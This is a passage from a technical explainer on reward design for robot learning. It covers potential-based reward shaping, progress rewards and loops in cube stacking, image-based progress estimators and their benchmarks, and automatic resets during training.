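Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping changes the best achievable value of each action from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The same subtraction applies to the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

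The theorem also has a converse. Any added reward that does not have this form will make a worse policy look best in some task, though not necessarily in every task, and Ng and colleagues include the qualification "unless further assumptions are made". One natural assumption is that certain transitions are impossible, such as a single action that raises a tower from one cube to four. Jenner and colleagues showed that even then, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is safe in all the remaining cases, provided that whenever two different next states are possible, the robot could have separate actions leading to them.

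SPOT's progress reward lacks this form, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it, but that does not prove that the reward fails at stacking. In the arithmetic above, finishing is best when the discount factor is 0.65, and looping is best when it is 0.9.

If progress is the potential and there is no discounting, lifting the top cube off a stack of three earns $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. Putting it back earns 0.25, which cancels the penalty. The numbers below use a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the finished tower.

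| Action at height three | SPOT's progress reward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the top cube | 0 | −0.30 |
| Put it back | 0.75 | 0.175 |
| Grasp a loose cube | 0.75 | −0.075 |
| Place it and finish | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total for looping forever | 3.55 | −0.75 |
| Total for finishing | 1.65 | 0.15 |

Finishing now is worth 0.9 more than looping, which is exactly the discounted value of the finished tower. The last placement earns 0.25 because the robot receives 1 for the tower but loses the potential of 0.75 when the trial ends.

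Discounting inside the shaping term can produce odd signals. At a discount factor of 0.65, correctly placing the third cube earns $0.65 \times 0.75 - 0.5 = -0.0125$, so the immediate feedback for good work is slightly negative. The robot still comes out ahead in the long run, but a beginner has not learned the long run yet. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that the discounted term made training unstable. They replaced it with the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 for the rest of the learning, and acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee. How much it gives up follows from a little algebra:

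$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The plain difference in potential between successive states equals the discounted shaping term plus a small reward for being in a good state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that extra reward is 1% of the potential per step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a system for estimating progress in precise manipulation, describes the plain difference as the straightforward option but uses the discounted form because it preserves the best policy.

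### The case for zero

The theorem describes the policy at the end of learning, whereas the argument for giving zero reward when progress is undone concerns robots that are still unskilled. Suppose an unskilled robot holds a cube above a stack of two. It has a 20% chance of placing the cube and a 30% chance of toppling the stack, and otherwise the cube lands on the table. Ignoring later rewards, the expected reward for an attempt is $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$ under SPOT's progress reward. A penalty of 1 for toppling lowers this to −0.15, so setting the cube down far from the stack, for a reward of 0, becomes the better choice.

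A skilled robot with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of toppling the stack would still average about 0.63 after the penalty, but a robot that avoids the stack may never become skilled. In SPOT the robot must choose an action at every step, but it can effectively do nothing by pushing a loose cube around.

Potential-based shaping can cause the same hesitation for a while. If there is no discounting and a topple leaves only the base, the beginner's attempt is worth $0.2 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 0.25 = -0.025$ in immediate shaping. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain why the hesitation is temporary. He showed that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting an ordinary learner with Q-values set to that potential. Progress then serves as a first guess at each state's value, which experience can correct. A fixed penalty for toppling is part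 of the task itself, so experience never removes it.

Sometimes a robot should undo progress. Hundt and colleagues note that it may have to take the top off a partial stack because of an earlier mistake. Suppose the third cube is so crooked that a fourth would stay up only one time in five. If the fourth doesn't stay up, the tower falls and the trial ends. The robot could instead take the crooked cube off, put it back straight and finish the tower every time. The table compares the two plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the finished tower.

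| Treatment of a reversal | Repair, then finish | Place the fourth cube anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Fixed penalty of 3 | −2.27 | −1.98 |
| Reversal ends the trial | 0 | 0.18 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.02 | −0.57 |

Repair is clearly the better plan, but a fixed penalty above about 2 makes the robot gamble instead. Ending the trial when the robot undoes progress has the same effect, because the repair begins by undoing progress. Potential-based shaping lowers the values of both plans by 0.75, so the robot still prefers repair. In this example, shaping is the only one of the three treatments that stops loops at any discount factor without ever discouraging a useful repair.

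That neutrality is a disadvantage for some learners. If the potential is zero at the end of every trial, an attempt that built three cubes and one that built none have the same total shaping reward. A Q-learner can still use the individual rewards, but a method that compares only attempts' total rewards gets no information about partial success. *Tev* (2026), which trains software agents on long tasks, gives up the theorem's guarantee for this reason. It rewards changes in progress so that failed attempts can have different totals, but any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one.

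None of these rules measures harm. If a cube cracks when a stack falls, potential-based shaping takes away some reward for the fall and returns it when the robot rebuilds the stack, even though the cube is still cracked. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot make a robot give up a dangerous shortcut that the task reward favors.

### Paying once and canceling at success

Loops can be prevented without penalizing the agent for going backward. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) trained agents in a simulated grid world to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". The method gives the agent a bonus $\lambda$ for completing a simpler instruction that seems relevant, such as going to the red ball. To prevent cycles like the bicycle's, it gives the bonus only once per episode for each simpler instruction.

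If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA then cancels the bonuses. At the final step $N$, it subtracts

$$\sum_{t \in T_S}\gamma^{t-N}\lambda,$$

where $T_S$ is the set of steps that earned a bonus. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 0.2 at steps 5 and 15 and succeeds at step 20, with a discount factor of 0.99. ELLA subtracts 0.44 at the end, slightly more than the 0.4 it paid, because the earlier bonuses had lost less value to discounting. The attempt is then worth exactly what it would have been worth without them, and the agent gains nothing by collecting extra bonuses on the way to the goal.

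Failed attempts keep their bonuses. Canceling those too would preserve the best policy, but Mirchandani and colleagues expect that it would slow learning, since every failed attempt would return to a total of zero. They instead keep the bonus small enough that no failure can be worth more than a success by the best policy:

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|G|}.$$

Here $H$ is the time limit, $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and $|G|$ is the number of simpler instructions. In one task, the time limit was 128 steps, there were 36 simpler instructions, and the reward fell from 20 for immediate success to 2 for success at the time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus would have to stay below about 0.015, far less than the main reward. If the best policy is known never to need more than 40 steps, this bound rises to about 0.27.

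ELLA sped up learning most clearly in tasks with a hard intermediate step, such as finding the right key before opening a locked door. It made no difference in tasks that consisted mostly of reaching an object, and it helped only slightly when there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions.

For the tower, a similar rule would reward each new height once per trial. Lifting and replacing the top cube would then earn nothing, and toppling the tower would carry no penalty. But the robot would get no guidance while rebuilding. After a fall from three cubes to one, it would have to place two cubes without reward before it could earn a reward for the fourth. SPOT rewards those placements again, which helps the robot recover but also makes it possible to earn rewards by repeatedly lifting and replacing the top cube.

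### What experiments have compared

A direct test of whether undoing progress should earn zero reward or a penalty would keep the robot, task and progress function the same and change only the reward for undoing progress. SPOT's published experiments compare the base, reversal, progress, trial and discounted rewards, none of which goes below zero, so they do not include this test. The later studies that come closest all change something else as well.

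*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns a reward from videos by estimating how far apart two frames are in time, with a negative value if they are in reverse order. When its developers removed the reversed pairs and trained it to predict only forward progress, performance dropped sharply in two tasks where failed grasps are common. This supports allowing negative rewards, but the change also removed the estimator's examples of things going wrong. The robot may have received positive rewards for failed grasps, which is a different mistake from giving them zero.

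Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run and compared rewarding good states with rewarding improvement. Both versions used the same three measures: how upright the body was, how close it was to a height of 0.60 meters, and how well the leg joints were aligned. The direct version rewarded the value of each measure at every step, much as SPOT rewards the level of progress, while the potential-based version rewarded the change in each measure.

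In ten training runs of each version, the potential-based learner learned only slightly faster than the direct learner and scored slightly higher on the running task itself. Its main advantage appeared when the researchers varied the weight of each measure from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based learner performed well across the range, while the direct learner sacrificed running to satisfy a heavily weighted measure. Rewarding an upright posture hurt running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct learner held its body at 0.596 meters, close to the target, while the potential-based learner held its body at 0.639 meters.

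This result is relevant to SPOT's sensitivity to the weight of a push. Rewarding changes in progress would probably make errors in that weight less harmful, but the study used a running task, which has no stack that could fall, and did not test reversals.

The most relevant recent system is AtomicRL. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, start with a robot policy trained on demonstrations and improve it by trial and error in simulation. They divide a long task into $K$ subtasks, and a separate network estimates which of $B$ levels of progress the robot has reached in the current one. The potential is

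$$\Phi = \frac{z - 1 + c/B}{K},$$

where $z$ is the number of the current subtask and $c$ is the level of progress within it. The shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi' - \Phi$, with $\Phi'$ as the potential after the action, and it can be negative. If a robot in the third of six subtasks slips from level 6 to level 2 out of 10, the potential falls from 0.433 to 0.367. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses 0.07.

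AtomicRL follows the theorem except that it gives no shaping reward on the last step of an episode, so the potential the robot has built up is never subtracted from its total reward. An attempt that runs out of time close to finishing the task therefore keeps a bonus. Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of the shaping reward as training proceeds, which also shrinks this bonus.

The potential also misses some lost progress in stacking tasks. The subtask number increases when the network classifies a subtask as complete, and the description includes no step for decreasing it. If each placement were a subtask, a robot that toppled three finished placements while working on the fourth would be penalized for at most its lost progress on the fourth, even though it had also undone the other three.

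Zhang and colleagues compared several rewards on ten simulated household tasks, with a weaker starting policy than in their main tests. They measured success rates over 50 trials per task.

| Reward | Standard learning rule | AtomicRL's learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each finished subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Change in progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Change in progress, fading out | Not given | 89.6% |

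The reward that can go negative did best under the standard rule but slightly worse than the subtask reward under AtomicRL's own rule. With 500 trials per figure, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The two rewards also differ in how often the robot receives them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of penalties.

The learning rule, which determines how far back the blame for a failure reaches, made a much larger difference. The standard rule passes each step's surprise, the amount by which the result was better or worse than predicted, back to earlier actions with a weight that shrinks at every step. If a robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, the negative surprise also lowers the estimates for the three it did well. AtomicRL multiplies any surprise passed from a failed subtask to an earlier one by a factor $\kappa$. With a weight of 0.95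 per step and a $\kappa$ of 0.3, a surprise of −1 counts as −0.26 instead of −0.86 for an action three steps earlier in the previous subtask.

With the finished-task reward, success was 78.2% at a $\kappa$ of 1 (the standard rule) and 87.8% at 0.3. Blocking the blame completely gave nearly the same result, 87.2%. SPOT's trial reward acts at the same boundary, but it stops later rewards from flowing back through a failure. Both methods risk losing useful information, since an off-center cube may be the reason a later placement fails. In these tasks, protecting good early work from blame mattered far more than keeping that information. The actions inside the failed subtask still received the full negative signal, so the robot learned from its failure without unlearning the steps that had gone well.

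## Estimating progress from images

Every reward in the last two sections depends on a measure of how much of the task is complete. SPOT uses the height of a stack or the length of a row, which software can measure in a depth image. Few tasks can be measured this way. No single length or count tracks progress in folding a shirt or mixing a cocktail, so researchers train networks to estimate progress from camera images.

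One image is often not enough to estimate progress. Suppose the gripper holds a cube above a stack of two. The robot may have just picked the cube up from the table, or taken it off a stack of three. The image shows the height of the stack, but not whether the last action added to progress or undid it. Sometimes the image doesn't even show how much progress the robot has made. A metal cocktail shaker looks the same from outside before and after the robot pours in the syrup. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, give the example of a robot that picks up several objects in turn. The first and second grasps look nearly identical, so a model without memory may assign them the same progress.

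### Scores, changes and rankings

One survey sorts progress models by what they output. The most common kind scores a single state, usually between 0 and 1. The easiest way to train it is to label each frame in recordings of successful attempts with the fraction of time that has passed. A frame 5 seconds into a 20-second demonstration gets 0.25. Alternatively, people rate the frames, or they mark only where each stage ends and a program fills in the values between. TOPReward needs no training for this purpose. It asks an existing vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

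Other models compare two observations and output a signed change in progress. Many, such as TimeRewarder, learn from the signed time between two frames of a demonstration. This output suits reinforcement learning because it directly rewards or penalizes what the robot has just done. However, a program has to add up many changes to find the total progress, and their errors add up too. If each of 100 estimates is 0.002 too high, the total is 0.2 too high.

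A ranking model learns from judgments about which of two states or attempts is better. As with DROPJ's clips, it is trained to give scores that reproduce those judgments. Comparisons are easier to collect than exact values, but they don't specify how much better one state or attempt is than the other. *Robometer* (2026) describes a widely used model that learns from both progress labels and comparisons of whole attempts.

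### Later frames are not always further along

Labeling frames by the fraction of the recording elapsed assumes that progress always rises. Suppose that in a 20-second recording the robot lifts a cup at second 8, drops it at second 10, picks it up again at second 14 and then sets it on a shelf. The frame at second 12 shows the cup on the table but is labeled 0.6, while the frame at second 8, with the cup in the gripper, is labeled 0.4. A network trained on such labels learns to score the drop as progress.

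Leaving out flawed recordings removes the wrong labels, but it also leaves the network with no training images of a fallen cup, so its score for one is unreliable. Many developers therefore also play demonstrations backward to create examples of decreasing progress. However, these reversed recordings show the gripper carrying the cup back and setting it down gently, so they still include no images of a cup on its side.

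*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests progress models on 2,792 recordings of two-armed robots performing 35 tasks. One test checks whether a model's progress scores rise in the right order during a successful attempt. Another plays the attempt forward and then backward, so the progress scores should rise and then fall. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get 100 on the first half of this test and −100 on the second, for an average of 0. A third test uses attempts in which similar scenes recur at different stages.

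The hardest test uses recordings of real failures. The score has to fall during the initial error and must not rise while the robot continues without correcting it. If the robot attempts a repair, the score should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the repair works and fall if it doesn't. A model passes a recording only if its score is right at every stage. A model that guessed each stage by an independent coin flip would pass about 17% of the time.

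| Model | Forward order | Forward, then backward | Recurring scenes | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward (32B) | 94 | 25 | 91 | 16% |
| Robometer | 86 | 89 | 2 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 96 | 90 | 33% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B), given one demonstration | 93 | 94 | 19 | 39% |

TOPReward's scores mostly keep rising when the video is played backward. Its high result on recurring scenes probably doesn't show memory, because progress still rises with time in those recordings. Robometer shows the opposite pattern. Robo-Dopamine had the best failure-and-recovery result of any model tested, at 39%. Liu and colleagues also used the largest drop in a model's score to locate the start of an error. Even the best model was off by a quarter of the recording on average, or 15 seconds in a one-minute attempt.

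A good result on one reversal test may not carry over to another. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, built a benchmark called LOOM from 300 recordings, many with several subtasks. When they played the recordings backward, Robometer's scores correlated at only 0.11 with the true progress.

### What a wrong estimate costs

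Suppose SPOT used such a model in place of its height measurement, and the robot grasped a cube but knocked a stack of three down to its base. The correct reward is 0. If the model misses the reversal and still estimates progress at 0.75, the robot receives 0.75, the same reward as for picking up a loose cube. If the model detects a reversal that didn't happen, a sound third placement receives 0 instead of 0.75, and the reset that follows in training takes apart a good stack.

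Potential-based shaping limits this damage because the potentials, including any errors in them, cancel over a whole attempt. If the model stays fixed during training and the potential ends at zero, a missed reversal cannot make toppling the stack part of the best policy, though it can still mislead the learner about a particular step and slow learning.

Some systems also use progress to decide when an attempt has failed. *Robometer* classifies an attempt as a failure if predicted progress drops sharply or stops rising. Suppose a detector stops 85% of bad attempts but also 10% of good ones. If 10 of 100 attempts are bad, it stops 8.5 bad attempts and 9 good ones on average. A plateau is an especially unreliable sign of failure because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, progress can plateau for a long time during careful alignment, even in a good attempt.

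### Drops and recoveries as comparisons

After a cup falls, a robot's exact progress is hard to estimate, but it is clearly less than just before the fall. *Event2Reward* trains a model on such comparisons. It starts with 99,198 recordings of real robots and keeps 72,592, of which 46,958 are failures. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and a human annotator independently marked where progress stalled, where the robot lost progress and regained it, where it lost progress for good, and where it got no further. Reviewers examined the disagreements. In one group of 8,146 recordings, GPT-5.6 Sol and the annotator chose the same main category for 87.6%. The labeling rules guard against false reversals. For example, a failed grasp counts as a loss only if the robot was already holding the object.

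Time labels from clean successes set the scale of the scores, and the marked events correct their direction. For a loss that the robot later repairs, training adds the penalty

$$\left[\,p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\,\right]_+^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the score during the loss, $\bar p_a$ the score before it, $\bar p_r$ the score after recovery, and $m$ a margin. The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. Suppose the model gives 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.10. Scoring the fallen cup at 0.70 costs $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, while any score up to 0.45 costs nothing. The annotator never has to decide what the fallen cup is worth.

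The developers tested a smaller version of this training on 46 simulated attempts in which progress was permanently lost. With time labels alone, the model satisfied 41.6% of the required comparisons. Adding the event comparisons raised this to only 54.5%. Training on the event comparisons alone raised it to 58.9%, but the model's scores then varied by an average of only 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a robot.

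Even this modest improvement had a large effect on learning. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate during training was 36.7% with the combined labels and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole attempts to the time labels instead gave 19.4%. Such comparisons can show that one attempt was better than another without showing when the worse one went wrong. *Event2Reward* uses its scores for potential-based shaping, which may help explain why a detector with so many errors was still useful.

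*Event2Reward* tested each method on real robots with 30 minutes of training per task. In three precise insertion tasks, the success rate was 23.3% with a reward for success alone, 37.8% with Robometer's progress reward, and 60.0% with *Event2Reward*'s own method. In three tasks that involved moving objects or pressing buttons, the rates were 66.7%, 81.7% and 90.0%, respectively. Adapting the model to each task required five successful and five flawed recordings, and a person took about a minute to mark the events in the flawed ones.

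### Human takeovers as labels

A person who supervises a robot and takes control when it gets into trouble also marks a failure without meaning to. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, use these takeovers as labels. Their model compares two frames and outputs a relative progress $\Delta$ between −1 and 1. For expert demonstrations and human recoveries, it learns the exact time between the frames. For the part of a subtask before a takeover, it learns only that progress should be negative, through the penalty

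$$\max(0, \Delta + m).$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.1, an estimate of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.4, and an estimate of −0.2 incurs none. The penalty doesn't set an exact negative target because a failing robot may be stalled, wandering or undoing its work. When Gu and colleagues required an exact negative value instead, the model's drop probability, a measure of how reliably the score falls around a failure, fell from 100% to 54% on one task.

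The model also must not compare a frame from before the takeover with one from after it, because the person's repair would then count as the robot's progress. In a cocktail task, allowing such comparisons raised the average score just before a takeover from −0.16 to 0.15, so failures looked like progress.

These labels can contain false reversals because the method treats everything in the subtask before the takeover as failure. If the robot reaches toward a bottle correctly for six seconds and then fumbles for four, the method labels all ten seconds as failure.

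On recordings from two real tasks it had not trained on, *ProgressFlip* had a drop probability of 85.4%, compared with 66.7% for STEAM, the strongest earlier method. A score that always fell would also do well on this measure. On a measure that also penalizes false alarms, where guessing gives 50, *ProgressFlip* scored 69.8 and STEAM 55.4. Both put the frames of successful attempts in almost perfect order, scoring 99.9 and 99.6, so this common test does not show the difference between them.

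Gu and colleagues use the scores to set how strongly a new policy copies each recorded action. An action's weight is proportional to $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is its score and $\beta$ controls how much the score matters. If $\beta$ is 0.2, a fumble that the model wrongly scores at 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight of one it correctly scores at −0.3, so missing a reversal teaches the robot to repeat the fumble.

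The method gets the fewest examples of failure to learn from when failures are irreversible, because supervisors intervene to prevent them. In a simulated pouring task, operators had to step in before the liquid spilled, so they recorded few clear failures. *ProgressFlip* achieved 52% success on this task, the same as STEAM.

### Progress within subtasks

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, divide a long task into subtasks that the user lists in words. The model first selects the unfinished subtask and then estimates progress within it. If $k$ subtasks come before the selected one, $p$ is the progress within it and $K$ is the number of subtasks, total progress is

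$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}.$$

Suppose a robot assembling a toy airplane has completed six of nine subtasks and is halfway through inserting a screw. Its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, because the six completed subtasks still count. To label a recording of the task, a person marks where each subtask ends and when execution is clumsy or fails, and a program computes the progress curve. Labeling this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress values directly.

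Selecting the wrong subtask can create a false reversal or a false jump forward. When the robot is halfway through the seventh subtask, the estimate should be 6.5. If the model picks the sixth subtask and correctly rates it as complete, the estimate falls to 6. If it picks the eighth and correctly rates it as not started, the estimate jumps to 7. After training on 15 labeled recordings of a toy car assembly, Grana selected the right subtask 94.7% of the time.

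The model's typical error was 0.31 of a subtask for the airplane and 0.26 for another toy car with up to 18 subtasks. The best competing models had errors of 0.45 and 0.32. These errors are small relative to the whole task, but dropping a half-inserted screw loses only 0.5 of a subtask, so an error of 0.31 could hide much of that loss. The averages also cover all frames, most of which contain no reversal.

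Cao and colleagues separately test whether a model detects reversals. To pass, the model's score must dip within three seconds of a failure and be higher again after recovery. A Robometer model retrained with Grana's labels passed in 70% of cases on the airplane and 85% on the car, but with three scores in the window, random numbers would pass 60% of the time. These results do not measure Grana's own ability to detect reversals.

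The formula treats completed subtasks as permanent, which is more reasonable for a bolted wing than for a tower. If each placement were a subtask and the whole tower fell during the fourth, resetting only the fourth would miss most of the damage. Xu and colleagues' labeling rules cover this case. In their cube-stacking example, a push that dislodges a block cancels the credit for placing it, even if the placement belonged to an earlier subtask. But their model, NimCritic, estimates each subtask separately and adds the results, keeping the final score of every earlier subtask. The formula that combines its estimates therefore cannot withdraw credit for earlier subtasks, even though the training labels can.

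Grana's most convincing practical result came from using estimated progress to decide when to plan. In a toy tractor assembly, the robot normally followed its policy. When progress stalled or the selected subtask jumped ahead, it paused, used a world model to generate four possible futures, and chose the one with the highest estimated progress. A false alarm delayed the robot but left the assembly intact. The robot completed 9 of 10 assemblies this way, compared with 2 of 10 without planning.

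### Withholding reward when unsure

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one successful demonstration per task. It uses a model trained on ordinary videos to detect whether two short clips show similar motion. As the robot trains, the model finds the clip in the demonstration that best matches what the robot has just done. The reward is 1 if the match is strong enough and comes later in the demonstration than any previously accepted match, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for a strong enough match is set by comparing clips of the demonstration with one another.

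| Best match in the demonstration | Strong enough? | Stored progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2, after a cube falls | Yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5, during rebuilding | Yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 | 1 |

RARM does not try to detect reversals, and its stored progress never falls. The robot therefore loses no reward for dropping a cube and earns none for redoing a step it has undone. ELLA's one-time bonuses have a similar effect, and both methods leave the robot without guidance while it rebuilds. Yang and colleagues chose to hold the estimate because failures in their training runs usually did not resemble any part of the demonstration, and seldom resembled an earlier part.

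The serious error for this method is a strong but wrong match. If the model accepts a match at 0.9 when true progress is 0.5, the robot earns an undeserved reward of 1, then nothing for real progress until it passes 0.9. The confidence check makes such errors less likely. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the check, and 1.89 times as much without it. With four other progress models, it earned between 82% and 97% as much. A single pair of attempts illustrates the mechanism but can't establish an error rate.

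Repetitive tasks are a known weakness of estimating progress from images, because one view may match several points in the demonstration. This problem would occur at every grasp when a robot builds a tower of identical cubes.

Yang and colleagues used the reward to improve an already trained policy on a real two-armed robot. The table gives successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
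|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding, where the robot rarely finished by chance and so rarely earned the reward for success.

### Better estimates and better policies

The hand-over results show that a progress reward can be worse than none. The robot succeeded 5 times in 30 with Robometer, compared with 14 times when it was rewarded only for success. Robometer's reward also lowered success from 66.4% to 56.4% in one group of simulated tasks in *Event2Reward*. Yet Robometer scored 89 on the forward-and-backward test in *RoboValue*. A model can score well on reversed videos and still mislead a robot learning by trial and error, because the robot keeps reaching situations that the videos do not contain.

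A better policy does not prove that the progress estimate is better, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the result also depends on exploration, the policy's design and how the scene is reset. Gu and colleagues provide an unusually clear example because they varied the learning rule and the progress model separately. They tested two real-world tasks, making a whiskey sour in 17 stages and clearing a table in 21, with 30 trials for each reported result.

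| Learning rule | Progress scores | Whiskey sour | Table clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy demonstrations | None | 0% | 6.7% |
| Copy human corrections too | None | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Weight by progress (AWR) | *ProgressFlip* | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Weight by progress (RA-BC) | *ProgressFlip* | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Weight by progress and difficulty | STEAM | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Weight by progress and difficulty | *ProgressFlip* | 76.7% | 90.0% |

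The rule in the last two rows gives more weight to stages where the robot often needed help. With identical progress scores, changing the rule raised success on the whiskey sour from 26.7% to 76.7%. Changing the progress model under the best rule raised it from 60.0% to 76.7% (18 successes to 23), which could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on table clearing, where the better progress model raised successes from 19 to 27.

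Cao and colleagues found that more accurate progress models led to equal or better policies when they held the learning method fixed, but they compared only four models on two tasks. When they used Grana to weight the actions in recordings of the airplane assembly, the new policy succeeded in 7 of 12 trials, compared with 5 of 12 when all actions counted equally and 4 of 12 when they used an older progress model, SARM2. These differences are too small to rank the models.

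## Resets, recovery and training in simulation

Even a perfect measure of progress can show that a stack has fallen only after the robot has lost its work. Designers can limit the harm from such mistakes by restoring the scene automatically, having the robot back away before anything breaks, or letting it make its early mistakes in a simulator.

### Who rebuilds the scene

During training, SPOT resets the scene whenever progress falls. In a simulator, a single command puts the cubes back at random positions, but on a real table someone has to move them. Hundt and colleagues had the arm do most of this work. Their program recorded where the robot had placed each cube. After a trial, the arm went through these places in reverse order, picked up the cubes and released them at random. People only had to return cubes that had left the workspace, and a walled bin would have made that unnecessary.

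The remembered positions are correct for a finished tower, but not if it falls. This does little harm in stacking, because a fall leaves the cubes scattered, which is how every trial begins. But if a robot breaks a cup or spills water, it can't restore the scene by moving objects around.

The SPOT paper is inconsistent about whether a progress reversal ends the trial. According to its text, a reversal in training leads to a physical reset, and an earlier version of the paper adds that toppling a stack ends the trial immediately. But the paper's illustration of the trial reward shows one trial of 14 actions in which the stack falls at the fifth action and the robot goes on to finish the tower. The training logs that jhu-lcsr published support the text. In one simulated run, the program detects a stack of one cube where it expected two, resets the objects and moves on to the next trial. The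 illustration may show a run with resets switched off, which the software allows.

The two accounts are equivalent for the trial reward, because in both, a reversal cuts earlier actions off from later rewards. They differ in what the robot practices. If the scene resets after every fall, the robot never has to continue from the mess it has made and might not learn how.

Stacking robots seem to recover from mistakes despite resets during training. The logs include two simulated tests, of about 100 trials each, in which the researchers switched situation removal off. The robot completed 92% of rows and 85% of stacks. *Good Robot! Now Watch This!* (Hundt, Murali and colleagues, 2021) reported that policies trained with SPOT finished 90% of the simulated trials in which they had made a mistake such as a progress reversal. A likely reason is that a fallen stack looks much like the start of a new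 trial, which the robot has practiced thousands of times. Resets could leave a gap in the training for failures that look different from the start, such as a cup lying on its side.

### Learning to reset

A robot can also learn the reset as a second task. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, then the reset policy tries to restore the starting state and receives a high reward in states that resemble it.

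The reset policy's Q-values also serve as a warning. Before the robot performs an action $a$ that the forward policy proposes, the program checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If the value is too low, the robot does not perform the action and the reset policy takes over, which is called an early abort. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, without discounting, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot may push a cube toward the middle of the table, where the estimate is 0.9, but not toward the edge, where it is 0.3.

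The robot learns from experience whether it can return, so unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, it needs no probabilistic model of its world. As the reset policy improves, the robot can return from more places and may explore further.

The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so the program trains several networks, usually 20, and compares them. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three networks estimate an action's value at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A pessimistic rule blocks the action because one value is below the threshold. A rule based on the average, 0.43, permits it, as does an optimistic rule that blocks an action only if all the values are too low. In a small grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. In larger simulated tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but having several networks mattered, since a learner with only one failed to learn a pushing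 task.

Early aborts don't prevent every failed reset. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program triggers a hard reset, in which a person restores the scene. Eysenbach and colleagues counted the hard resets the robot needed and compared the total with that of an ordinary learner, which gets one after every attempt.

- A simulated arm pushed a puck that could slide out of reach. It learned somewhat more slowly than the ordinary learner but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets.
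- A simulated runner practiced on top of a cliff. It needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

When the arm was allowed one reset attempt before a hard reset, it needed 64% fewer hard resets than the ordinary learner. Allowing four attempts cut the number by another factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. Each figure is the median of up to five runs, excluding any that failed to solve the task, so the method may be less dependable than it appears.

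Sometimes the reset is the skill the designer wants. In one test, the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy put it back. At first, early aborts kept the peg close to the hole, where insertion was easy. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later, so it had to insert the peg from farther away. The robot learned to insert the peg this way, while a learner that always started with the peg outside the hole never did.

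Leave No Trace protects the robot while it learns, but the method can avoid a danger only after encountering it or a similar one. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of the workspace, and they suggest assigning a separate penalty to each kind of reset. They ran all their experiments in simulation. On a real robot, the program would also have to recognize from camera images whether a reset had worked.

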